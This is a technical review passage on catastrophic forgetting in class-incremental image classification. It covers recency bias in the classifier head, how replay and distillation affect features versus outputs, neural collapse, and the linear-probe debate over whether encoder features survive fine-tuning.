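In ordinary training, images of class A raise A's score and images of other classes lower it. During fine-tuning on new classes, there are no more images of A, so its score is only lowered. Replay restores some of the balance. In the last task of ten-task CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, each old class has about 22 images and each new class has 500. One pass over these 7,000 images raises an old class's score about 22 times and lowers it about 6,978 times, while a new class's score is raised 500 times and lowered 6,500 times. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) explains plain replay's bias toward recent classes in this way. Masana and colleagues also found this bias in the trained head, where the latest classes have longer weight vectors and larger constants added to their scores.

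Distillation can pass the bias from the old network to the new one. *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on ImageNet in ten tasks of 100 classes, with all labels, 10,000 stored images and a distillation loss, and tested it without the task identity. After the last task, the network assigned images from earlier tasks mostly to the newest one. The frozen copy used for distillation likewise assigned images from a new task overwhelmingly to classes from the most recent task it had learned, and the distillation loss trained the current network to do the same. To reduce the bias, *SS-IL* computes one softmax over the old classes for stored images and another over the new classes for new images, so that a new image no longer lowers the score of any old class.

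Such remedies are still in use. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists both the separated softmax and the "labels trick", which computes the softmax only over classes present in the current batch. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that, where classes can return in later tasks, freezing the head weights of absent classes removed much of the recency bias from a weight-regularisation method.

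However, freezing the old weights does not solve the problem when old classes never return. In Masana and colleagues' class-incremental run on ten-task CIFAR-100, which stored no images, freezing left final accuracy at 10.1%. In the example above, freezing the weights for A and B would stop their scores from falling, but C's score would still rise by 0.26 on the old photograph. Restricting the softmax to the new classes removes that rise on average, because the new classes' score changes then add up to zero, but no training step then compares a new class with an old one.

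In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of the accuracy loss comes from the classifier head. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of twenty classes, with all labels, distillation, 2,000 stored images and no task identity at test time. They then froze the encoder and retrained only the head on every training image from old and new classes. Accuracy over all 100 classes improved by 20% but remained below that of joint training, and they attribute the remaining gap to the features.

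Wu and colleagues' method, BiC, replaces each new class's score $o_k$ with $\alpha o_k + \beta$ and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small balanced set of held-out images. This needs far less data than full retraining. They also suggested that replay leaves a bias because the few stored images of an old class occupy a narrower region of feature space than the whole class does, so the classifier head draws its boundary too close to the old class.

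### What the same step does to the encoder

The gradient continues from the scores into the features:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sum_k (p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y])\, w_k$$

For the image of class C, gradient descent moves the features in the direction $0.860\,w_C - 0.629\,w_A - 0.231\,w_B$, towards the new class's weight vector and away from the old ones. This changes encoder weights that all classes share, so the features of cats and dogs also move, although the batch contains neither. The mean feature vector of each old class drifts, but its head weights still point to where the class used to be. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) calls this movement projection drift and distinguishes it from forgetting in the output layer.

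To a first approximation, a training step on a new task lowers an old task's loss if the inner product of the two tasks' gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, use this in an upper bound on forgetting that holds for any architecture, provided the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as the weights change. The bound for the old training images is lower when the gradients have been more aligned over training. It also has a term that depends on the squared learning rates, which grows with the number of steps per task if the learning rate is constant and shrinks if the rate keeps falling across task boundaries. The bound concerns the network's loss, so it doesn't separate damage to the head from damage to the features.

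The later layers of the encoder change most. Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. They used all the labels and a separate head for each task, so the network was told at test time which task each image came from. The similarity between each layer's representations before and after the second task, measured by centred kernel alignment, stayed high in the early layers and fell sharply in the later ones. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the latest layers to their values from before the second task recovered much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the earliest layers.

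A linear classifier was also trained on the activations of the whole network after the second task. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task's five classes, without a replay buffer.

| Network | Before second task | After second task | Linear classifier on all layers | Same classifier, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| VGG | 79.7 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 54.3 |
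| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.5 | 80.2 | 44.7 |

The linear classifier recovers most of the lost accuracy, which shows that the information was still somewhere in the network. But the classifier can use every layer, and after the second task it relied more on the early ones. Its recovery therefore doesn't show how much information remains in the last layer, the input to the head, and researchers disagree about that.

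Some forgetting happens because a new head starts with random weights, so its first gradients push the encoder in directions that have little to do with the new classes. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only the new head for up to five epochs before unfreezing the other layers, the network lost less accuracy on the first task and did about as well on the second. They also found that elastic weight consolidation and replay both reduce forgetting mainly by keeping the later layers stable.

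*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2022) found the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of an image. The study trained a small network from random weights on 15 object classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset and then on 5 more, with no task identity at test time. To measure drift, it fed the updated network's activations into the remaining layers of the old copy. After fine-tuning, this combined network kept about 30% of the original score on the old classes. With elastic weight consolidation it kept about 90%, but the updated network itself scored 28.1 on those classes, against 55.7 for a network trained on all the classes together. Elastic weight consolidation had therefore largely preserved the encoder but not the classification layers.

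Their errors follow the overlap rule from the worked example. Without replay, the networks labelled buses, cars and boats as trains, and cows and horses as sheep. They mostly labelled old objects that resembled no new class as "background", as the second task's labels also did.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) links this drift to how much the encoder learns. It reports that networks forget little in a "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the features, and much more when they learn features strongly. Strong feature learning helps only when the tasks are very similar.

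### Replay protects the features before the head

A replay buffer should help both parts, but not equally. In December 2025, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, measured how output forgetting and feature forgetting fall as the buffer grows. (They call the two shallow and deep forgetting, and the version at the 2026 ICLR conference has the title *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with neural collapse*.)

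Every run had ten tasks and full labels, in four combinations of data and network:

- CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights
- CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet
- Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights
- CUB-200, about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested buffers that kept a fixed share of every past task, from 0% to 100%. On CIFAR-100, a 1% buffer holds 5 images per class and a 5% buffer holds 25. Each batch contained an equal number of images from every task, and each task got the same number of updates. They repeated each run with three random class orders and covered the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings. After the last task, they compared the network's own accuracy on each earlier task with that of a logistic-regression probe fitted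 to the network's frozen features on the full labelled dataset.

Small replay buffers prevented most feature forgetting. Output forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap closed only when the buffer approached the size of the original data. The gap was wide in the class- and domain-incremental settings and much smaller in the task-incremental one, where each task has its own head. It also appeared on CIFAR-100 with three other replay methods, including *iCaRL*. In the class-incremental runs, part of the output forgetting again comes from the growing number of classes.

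The pre-trained networks showed almost no feature forgetting, even with the smallest buffers. Their output forgetting still depended on buffer size, so a good starting encoder largely confines forgetting to the classifier head.

Lanzillotta and colleagues present these results as curves. They give exact numbers only for a harder variant, in which CIFAR-100 comes in four tasks of 25 classes and the features pass through a layer of just 10 dimensions before the head. With a 5% buffer, forgetting in percentage points was:

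| Setting | Output forgetting | Feature forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.27 | 26.15 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.38 | 35.07 |
| Task-incremental | 18.45 | 14.89 |

In the class-incremental setting, the features lost 26 points, half as much as the output but still a considerable loss. Small buffers protect features less well when the features have limited capacity.

Output forgetting persisted even with balanced batches, in which an old class gets as many increases as a new one. It therefore needs an explanation other than the imbalance of 22 images against 500.

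### Neural collapse as an explanation

Lanzillotta and colleagues start from neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network classifies all its training images correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two of $K$ classes, which is an angle of 120 degrees for three classes. The weight vectors in the head also line up with the class means.

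When some classes have far fewer training images than others, a degenerate form of neural collapse called minority collapse appears. Below a critical ratio of rare-class to common-class images, the head's weight vectors for the rare classes become indistinguishable, and their features shrink towards the origin. Old classes without replay are the extreme case because they have no training images. Sampling the buffer so that every class appears equally often prevents minority collapse. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured ordinary neural collapse over all classes seen so far in the class-incremental runs with a 5% buffer and balanced batches.

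**Old data without replay.** The class means of the current training data span a small part of feature space called the active subspace, which has $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. Once the head's weights lie entirely in this subspace, changing features outside it cannot affect the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues use this to prove that gradient descent then leaves the active subspace fixed and changes the features outside it only through weight decay. The theorem assumes that the head has fully aligned with the class means, and the proof uses a first-order approximation of the network.

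They then hypothesize that forgotten images behave like images of classes the network has never seen, so the mean features of an old class have no component in the active subspace. They tested this on CIFAR-100 without replay. Soon after each task switch, the old class means lost nearly all their component in the active subspace and, by this measure, became indistinguishable from the means of classes the network had not yet been trained on.

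Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, it multiplies the part of the old features outside the active subspace by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. The CIFAR-100 runs from random weights used $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, with about 15,600 steps per task. If the rule held throughout a task, the old class means would keep about 86% of their length.

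To relate this to forgetting, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio between two classes, the squared distance between their means divided by their total variance:

$$\text{SNR}(c, c') = \frac{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c + \Sigma_{c'})}$$

For old classes without replay they prove that, up to constant factors, the ratio after $n$ steps is

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2n}} + 1\right)^{-1}$$

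where $\beta$ is the squared length of the current class means, which sets how widely old images scatter within the active subspace. If $\beta$ is 1 and the decay factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2n}$ is also 1, the expression is 0.5. If decay halves that factor, the expression falls to 0.33. But weight decay also restrains $\beta$, and if $\beta$ drops to 0.25 at the same time, the expression rises to 0.67. The same setting can erase old classes or help preserve them.

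In one test of this formula, Lanzillotta and colleagues observed that $\beta$ grows from task to task, which should speed up forgetting. They traced the growth to the small initial weights of each new head and removed it by initializing new weights at the length of the old ones. Final forgetting and accuracy hardly changed, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting in real runs comes from this term.

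**What replay adds.** A second hypothesis covers the case with a buffer. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old class as a mixture, with a share $\pi$ that behaves like fully collapsed training data and a share $1-\pi$ that behaves like unseen data. The share $\pi$ rises with the buffer's size. Under this model they prove that the signal-to-noise ratio settles at a level proportional to

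$$r^2 = \frac{\pi^2}{(1-\pi)^2}$$

so it never falls to zero if the buffer contains anything at all. The guarantee says little about accuracy, though. With $\pi = 0.5$ the level is 1, and with $\pi = 0.1$ it is 0.012. If all the variation behind a ratio of 0.012 lies along the line between the two class means, a linear classifier does little better than chance. If the same variation spreads evenly over the 512 features of a ResNet-18 and follows a normal distribution, the classifier gets only about 4% of images wrong. The theorem also says nothing about how $\pi$ depends on the number of stored images, and the paper's statements about that rate conflict. That small buffers suffice is therefore a measurement.

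The theorem also doesn't imply that replay always improves accuracy. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proves that replaying old samples can make forgetting worse in an over-parameterised model. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns whether classes remain separable after neural collapse under balanced replay, while the paper's result concerns performance on old tasks.

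The last part of the account, which explains why the head fails, is supported by measurements but not proved. Training collapses the features of the few stored images of an old class very tightly around their mean, and the smaller the buffer, the tighter the collapse. Other images of the class don't collapse this way, so the head has to draw a boundary using points that show almost none of the class's real variation.

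Suppose the cats stored in the buffer all sit at (1, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space and the stored dogs at (−1, 0). A head that labels an image a cat when the first feature is positive gets every stored image right. So does a head that labels it a cat when twice the first feature minus the second is positive. Now suppose that cats in general are spread along the line through (1, 0) and (2, 2), and dogs along the parallel line through (−1, 0) and (0, 2). The second head still gets every image right, but the first labels a cat at (−0.5, −3) a dog. The stored images give no reason to prefer the second head. A linear probe trained on all the old images would find it, because the features still separate the two classes.

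Lanzillotta and colleagues tested which errors matter by building classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet with linear discriminant analysis, which needs only the class means and a shared covariance matrix describing how features vary within a class. The classifier was most accurate when both were computed from the full data. Ignoring the covariance lowered accuracy sharply. Taking the means from the buffer lowered it further, because stored images end up farther from the centre than the class as a whole. When both the means and the covariance came from the buffer, accuracy fell below that of the network's own head. Five stored images can show variation in at most four directions, while a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and the covariance mismatch persisted until the buffer held almost all the data.

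Lanzillotta and colleagues also derive that the error in a buffer's mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the buffer's size, so halving the error takes four times as many images. They call this a rule of thumb, because the calculation treats the stored images as a fresh random sample, although the network has trained on them. The framework describes networks at the end of training. They acknowledge that it leaves out the first steps after a task switch, when much of the forgetting probably begins.

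### Overlap and displacement in 2026 studies

Two 2026 studies examine those intermediate stages. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known ingredients so that they could follow how a network stores each one. The network had fewer dimensions than there were ingredients per task, so it had to store several ingredients in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It trained on the tasks in order with a replay buffer.

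Wasilewski and colleagues found that overlap between features dipped at each task switch and then grew again, but did not by itself cause forgetting. Features with short vectors and heavy overlap faded fastest, while strongly represented ones survived even when they shared directions with others. This agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that overlap is necessary but not sufficient for forgetting, and with the idea that weak remnants of old classes are fragile. The support is indirect, because the study tracked the length of each feature's vector, which doesn't measure whether a classifier head could still tell classes apart, and inferred the pattern from a flexible equation fitted to toy data.

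In *Geometry of Forgetting*, Kazanskii (2026) measured how far each image's features move from one epoch to the next. In training with replay on MNIST, split into five tasks, this displacement peaked at every task switch, and the number of newly misclassified images peaked one epoch later. Kazanskii also tested whether displacement identifies which images the network forgets, using a score in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 on MNIST, 0.70 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.51 on Tiny-ImageNet.

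Feature movement is thus a poor guide to forgetting on the largest of the four datasets, as one would expect if features can move without losing information. Yet limiting this movement reduced forgetting there too. Kazanskii stored each buffer image's features when the image entered the buffer and penalised later departures from them. With the best penalty strength tried, mean forgetting under replay fell from 27.75% to 19.34% on CIFAR-10 with 400 stored images per task, and from 56.85% to 50.89% on Tiny-ImageNet with 800. The penalty keeps old features close to those the old head weights were trained on, so it could reduce output forgetting even if the features would have remained separable without it.

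## Whether features survive ordinary supervised training

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much of an encoder's knowledge survives fine-tuning. Davari and colleagues concluded that the features of an unprotected network lose far less information than its accuracy suggests. Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, accepted that individual features can degrade but wrote that "representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are largely separate issues". Hess and colleagues replied in 2023 that features lose newly learned information about as thoroughly as the output does. Both sides fitted linear probes and saw the same pattern in the raw scores, so they disagree about what to compare those scores with.

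### High probe scores after fine-tuning

Davari and colleagues studied task-incremental learning, with full labels and a separate head for each task. They probed each old task separately, using all of its training images. Their sequences ranged from two tasks on CIFAR-10 to 200 five-class tasks on a 32-pixel version of ImageNet. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on ten-task CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 10%. They state the replay buffer's size per class in one place and per task in another, and the table uses the per-class version.

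| Training method | Network on task 1, after task 1 | Network on task 1, after task 10 | Probe on task 1, after task 10 | Probe, mean of all tasks after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 | 73.4 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

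Fine-tuning reduced the network's task 1 accuracy by 61 points, from 82.2%, when measured with its own head. A linear probe, meaning a new linear layer trained on the same features, scored 64.8%. If a probe would also have scored 82.2% before fine-tuning, probe accuracy fell by about 17 points. The training methods also differ less under the probe. Replay with 20 images per class beat fine-tuning by about 40 points with the network's own head, but by only 11 with a probe.

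The pattern held on larger images. Davari and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on photographs of 200 bird species. The network's own ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.59% to 50.89%, while a probe on the ImageNet classes scored 64.49%. With Learning without Forgetting, the network's own accuracy was 63.58%, about 13 points higher than with fine-tuning, but the probe scored 67.23%, less than 3 points higher.

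On ten-task CIFAR-100, giving a ResNet-18 four times as many channels barely changed its final task 1 accuracy with its own head (21.2% against 20.8%), but raised its probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%. A 101-layer network of the original width scored 19.8% with its own head and 67.9% with a probe. An earlier study that measured only the networks' own accuracy had concluded that size reduces forgetting only in pre-trained networks. The probe scores suggest that size also helps networks trained from random weights, though some of the gain may have nothing to do with retention, because a wider network gives the probe more features to work with.

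Davari and colleagues also probed each block of a ResNet trained on two five-class halves of CIFAR-10, repeating a set-up from Ramasesh and colleagues. After the second task, the network's own accuracy on the first was 63.64%, down from about 85%. The probes gave these accuracies on the first task, in per cent:

| Block | Before task 2 | After task 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earliest) | 63.54 | 64.62 | +1.08 |
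| 1 | 68.24 | 69.50 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 71.62 | 71.34 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 77.64 | 76.52 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 80.06 | 78.98 | −1.08 |
| 5 (last) | 85.82 | 80.10 | −5.72 |

After the second task, the last block had lost about four fifths of its contribution to probe accuracy. Its gain over the block below fell from 5.8 points to 1.1. Davari and colleagues took the last block's overall loss of 5.72 points as a sign that forgetting there is mild, and the early blocks lost almost nothing. In a VGG network, the last block added 3.0 points before the second task and nothing afterwards.

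Two other training losses gave features that lasted longer. A supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of images in a batch that share a label and pushes the others apart. SimCLR's loss does the same for two altered copies of one image, without using labels. On ten-task CIFAR-100, the supervised contrastive network ended with a probe score of 70.4% on task 1, compared with 64.8% for cross-entropy and 70.1% for Learning without Forgetting. Its score fell at first and then rose as the network trained on later tasks. SimCLR's score started lower, fell once and then stayed nearly flat. In the 200-task sequence, fine-tuning with cross-entropy eventually caught up with Learning without Forgetting, and the supervised contrastive network overtook replay with five images per class.

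These networks had no access to task 1 images after the first step, so a rising score on that task means that later tasks must have taught features that also help with the old classes. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects both what the network retained and what it learned later.

### Forgetting relative to what a task added

Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet into 20 five-class tasks, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 of them, and held one back. All images had labels, each task had its own head, and the main runs used no replay buffer. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the classes.

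Their argument starts from the score before a task begins. A network's new head can only guess at classes it has not learned, but a probe on the same network already does better than chance, because earlier tasks have taught useful features. The probe has less to gain from the new task, so it also has less to lose. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the gain. If the accuracy on a task is $a_{\text{before}}$ just before the network trains on it, $a_{\text{after}}$ just after and $a_{\text{later}}$ once further tasks have followed, the relative forgetting of that task is

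$$\frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{later}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 60% on a task before the network trains on it, 80% just after and 65% a few tasks later. It has lost 15 of the 20 points it gained, or 75%. The network's own head starts at 20%, which is chance for five classes. If it rises to 80% and later falls to 35%, it has lost 45 of the 60 points it gained, also 75%. Absolute forgetting is three times larger at the output, but relative forgetting is the same.

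In the experiments, the network soon lost nearly all of what it gained from each task, in both its output and its features. The exceptions were the first few tasks, especially task 1, where relative forgetting in the features levelled off while the output continued to lose accuracy. The network starts task 1 with random weights, so its gain on that task includes general visual features that training on every later task reinforces.

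To test this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, and repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Any accuracy the second network reaches on the missing task must come from the other tasks. Immediately after training on a task, the full network's probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 points higher than the second network's, or 15 on average. After all 19 tasks, the gap was 0.1 to 2.3 points, or 1.0 on average. All nine final gaps are positive, so a trace may remain, but in most cases the standard error is about as large as the gap. Marczak and colleagues found a similar advantage of about 2 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 before CIFAR-100 over networks that were not trained on CIFAR-10 first.

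However, the comparison cannot distinguish retained features from relearned ones. If both networks can detect fur at the end, the one that trained on the task may have kept that ability or learned it again from a later task. Relative forgetting is also unstable when a task improves probe accuracy only slightly. If accuracy rises from 79% to 80% and returns to 79%, relative forgetting is 100% for a loss of one point.

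### Knowledge accumulation

Hess and colleagues also asked whether forgetting matters to someone who only wants good general features. They measured knowledge accumulation, which they define as how much a network's probe accuracy on an unseen task exceeds that of a network with random weights. With fine-tuning, probe accuracy on the unseen task rose as training went on, which seems to support Zhang and colleagues' view that forgetting does not hold back representation learning.

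To find out how much probe accuracy would have risen without forgetting, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the encoder after every task, joined the features of all the copies and fitted one probe to them. This ensemble learns exactly as the fine-tuned network does but keeps everything it learns. It gained 36.5 points over random weights, against 24.9 for fine-tuning. From the end of task 1, where the two are identical, the ensemble improved by 27.4% and fine-tuning by 9.3%. Compressing the ensemble's features to the size of a single encoder's reduced its advantage slightly.

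The table compares other methods in the same experiment. The first numeric column gives the probe accuracy on each task just after the model learns it, averaged over tasks. The second gives the gain on the held-out task, in points.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Gain on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of saved encoders | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
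| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1 | 30.9 |
| Weight regularisation (MAS) | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

Replay with 20 images per class reduced forgetting but gained no more on the unseen task than fine-tuning did. Hess and colleagues suggest this is because replay learned less from each new task. Learning without Forgetting did best among the single networks. A comparison with a network that had skipped an old task showed that, unlike replay and MAS, it also kept some information specific to that task. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, forgets nothing, but its features were the least useful on other tasks.

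Hess and colleagues found the same trends on ten-task CIFAR-100, though some effects were smaller. When they trained with a supervised contrastive loss or with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, the gain from any one task again mostly disappeared. They chose not to call this forgetting catastrophic because networks trained with these losses have no output accuracy to compare it with.

### Why both results can hold

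Davari and colleagues found that a new classifier can still recognise the old classes fairly well from the encoder's features. Hess and colleagues measured how much of that accuracy depends on the encoder having trained on those classes, and found that it was about one point by the end of their sequence. Both findings can be true of the same network if most of the features the classifier uses are common to many classes.

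Each comparison leaves something out. Davari and colleagues did not report how well a probe did on a task before the network trained on it, or include a network that skipped a task. Most of their results are for task 1, whose features Hess and colleagues found most robust, although three other tasks showed similar trends. Relative forgetting does not measure how much accuracy remains. Someone with labels for the old classes can use features that give 65% probe accuracy, regardless of which task the network learned them from.

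Newer work suggests that accuracy at the output falls partly because the features move and partly because they lose information. *Lost or Hidden?* tested a fine-tuned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, with the task identity given at test time. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 93.30% to 66.94%. A linear map from the new features back to the old ones let a classifier trained on the old features regain most of the lost accuracy, but not all. Recovery was complete only for Learning without Forgetting. With fine-tuning on ten tasks of Tiny-ImageNet, the map recovered somewhat less as more tasks followed. The study did not include a network that skipped a task, so its results don't show whether the recovered information came from the old task or from later ones.

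Whether features survive may also depend on how long training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to generate sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then continued training on data without half of the expansions. The models soon stopped generating the removed expansions, but they kept representing them as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues attribute the eventual loss of these features to noise that accumulates over the weight updates. Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruples the time until the features do. Weight decay made the features disappear sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented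 their loss.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then on only one. These results apply only loosely to image classifiers. The restricted grammar contained nothing new to learn, so nothing required the features to change quickly, whereas a class-incremental network has to accommodate new classes.

### Relearning from a few labels

If an encoder keeps much of what a new classifier needs, methods that protect the network may matter less to users who have some old labels. Sun and colleagues tested this in runs that gave each probe 10% of an old task's labels. On CIFAR-100, that is 50 labelled images per class, a tenth of the full 500 but ten times as many as in the smaller replay buffer in Davari and colleagues' study.

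The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into twenty tasks of five classes each. Each test covered only one task's classes, so guessing would score 20%.

| Training method | kNN | Linear probe | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.76 | 85.90 | 91.99 |
| Weight regularisation (SI) | 79.83 | 88.38 | 88.73 |
| Replay with distillation (DER) | 80.58 | 88.34 | 91.31 |
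| Head first, then whole network | 79.45 | 88.60 | 92.63 |

When evaluated with kNN, SI and DER scored 9 to 10 points higher than fine-tuning. Their lead fell to about 2.5 points with a linear probe trained on the same labels, and fine-tuning scored higher than both after the whole network was retrained. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, DER stayed ahead of fine-tuning after retraining, but by only 0.28 points (95.21% against 94.93%). The protection these methods give is therefore much less useful when the network can be retrained, although scores after retraining reflect relearning as well as retention.

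The last row of the table is the method Sun and colleagues propose, which they took from research on transfer learning. For each new task, it trains only the head first and then the whole network, the same order as in Li and Hoiem's original Learning without Forgetting with its warm-up step. It stores no old images or weights. With all labels and a kNN test, it scored 64.25% on ten-task Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 57.12% for fine-tuning and 58.55% for SI. On satellite photographs that arrived continent by continent, it raised accuracy from 53.22% to 56.03%.

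### Telling apart classes from different tasks

Davari and colleagues probed one task at a time and left class-incremental learning to future work. Hess and colleagues also probed one task at a time, so these probes do not measure whether the features separate classes from different tasks. Davari and colleagues came closest in an extra experiment, where they fitted a probe to all 100 CIFAR-100 classes after each step. The supervised contrastive network beat Learning without Forgetting and came close to replay with a small buffer, but this comparison between methods does not show how much fine-tuning reduced the separation between classes.

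A network can still distinguish the old classes from one another while mislabelling almost all old images as new classes. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) trained a network with one shared head on the handwritten digits 0–4 and then on 5–9, using elastic weight consolidation. On images of the old digits, the network was right 84.4% of the time when it had to choose only among the old digits. When it could choose any digit, it labelled 98.7% of those images as new ones. A test restricted to the old digits would not have revealed this failure. The failure was measured at the output, however, and a new head might correct much of it.

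A new head can correct such errors only if the encoder represents the differences between the tasks' classes, which it may never have learned from training on the tasks separately. This may be part of the reason fine-tuning with replay scored 18 points lower than joint training under Cha and colleagues' linear probe.

### The cost of training on separate data

In 2026, Hess and colleagues tried to measure what separate training costs, an effect they attribute to the loss of co-observation. They compared four ways of training on a dataset that arrives in parts:

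- Fine-tuning trains one network on each part in turn.
- The ensemble joins the features of the encoders saved after each part, as in the 2023 study.
- Incremental joint training continues with one network but trains it at each stage on all the data so far.
- Offline joint training starts from random weights with all the data at once.

They attribute the gap between fine-tuning and the ensemble to forgetting, and the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training to the lack of co-observation. Incremental joint training can still perform worse than offline training because a network may learn less readily after long training, an effect called loss of plasticity.

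Hess and colleagues used MNIST digits to show what co-observation can provide. They first trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, then to tell 0–4 from 5–9 on images with added noise. The final test was to tell odd from even on noisy images, which requires the distinction from the first task and the tolerance to noise from the second. The ensemble beat fine-tuning, and both forms of joint training beat the ensemble. The ensemble had features for odd and even digits and features that cope with noise, but none that did both.

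The main experiments used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, each split at random into four equal parts. The table gives linear-probe accuracy (%) over all 100 classes after training on the fourth part. The supervised and Barlow Twins networks are ResNet-18s. I-JEPA, a self-supervised method that predicts the features of hidden parts of an image, used a vision transformer. All the networks started from random weights, and none used a replay buffer.

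| Training | CIFAR-100, supervised | ImageNet-100, supervised | ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.64 | 78.27 | 69.25 | 53.83 |
| Ensemble | 70.39 | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Incremental joint | 74.29 | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |
| Offline joint | 75.18 | 83.68 | 76.42 | 69.35 |

On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning ended 10.5 points below offline joint training. By this breakdown, forgetting accounted for 5.8 of those points, the lack of co-observation for 3.9 and lost plasticity for 0.9. With supervised training on ImageNet-100, forgetting accounted for 2.3 points and the lack of co-observation for 2.2. For I-JEPA, lost plasticity was the largest of the three factors, at 6.7 points.

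The ensemble only approximates a network that never forgets, because each saved encoder comes from a network that was forgetting as it trained and may have learned less as a result. Hess and colleagues checked this by building the ensemble from networks trained with distillation, which raised its accuracy slightly or not at all. The gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training also persisted when they divided ImageNet-100 into 8 or 12 parts.

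Because the split was random, every part contained images of every class, and the network could compare cats with cows at every stage. The measured gap therefore comes only from seeing fewer images at a time. In class-incremental learning, many pairs of classes never appear together, so the gap could well be larger, but this experiment does not measure that.

Hess and colleagues used the same comparison to separate the effects of replay and distillation. Replay puts old and new images in the same batch, so it can restore some co-observation as well as prevent forgetting, whereas distillation passes on only what the earlier network learned. In the supervised runs on ImageNet-100, Learning without Forgetting reached 79.93%, slightly below the ensemble's 80.55%. Replay scored 79.41% with 1,250 stored images from each part, matched the ensemble with 6,250, and reached 81.27% with 12,500, or about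 30% of the data by the paper's count.

By Hess and colleagues' figures, the largest buffer closes about a third of the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training for supervised training, 60% for Barlow Twins and 14% for I-JEPA, although they describe it as closing half. The contrast between replay and distillation is also less clear without labels. On Barlow Twins, CaSSLe, a distillation method for self-supervised training, scored 72.07%, which is 0.8 points above the ensemble and slightly above replay with 6,250 images per part, even though distillation gives the network no old images to compare with the new ones.

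## Supervised contrastive losses

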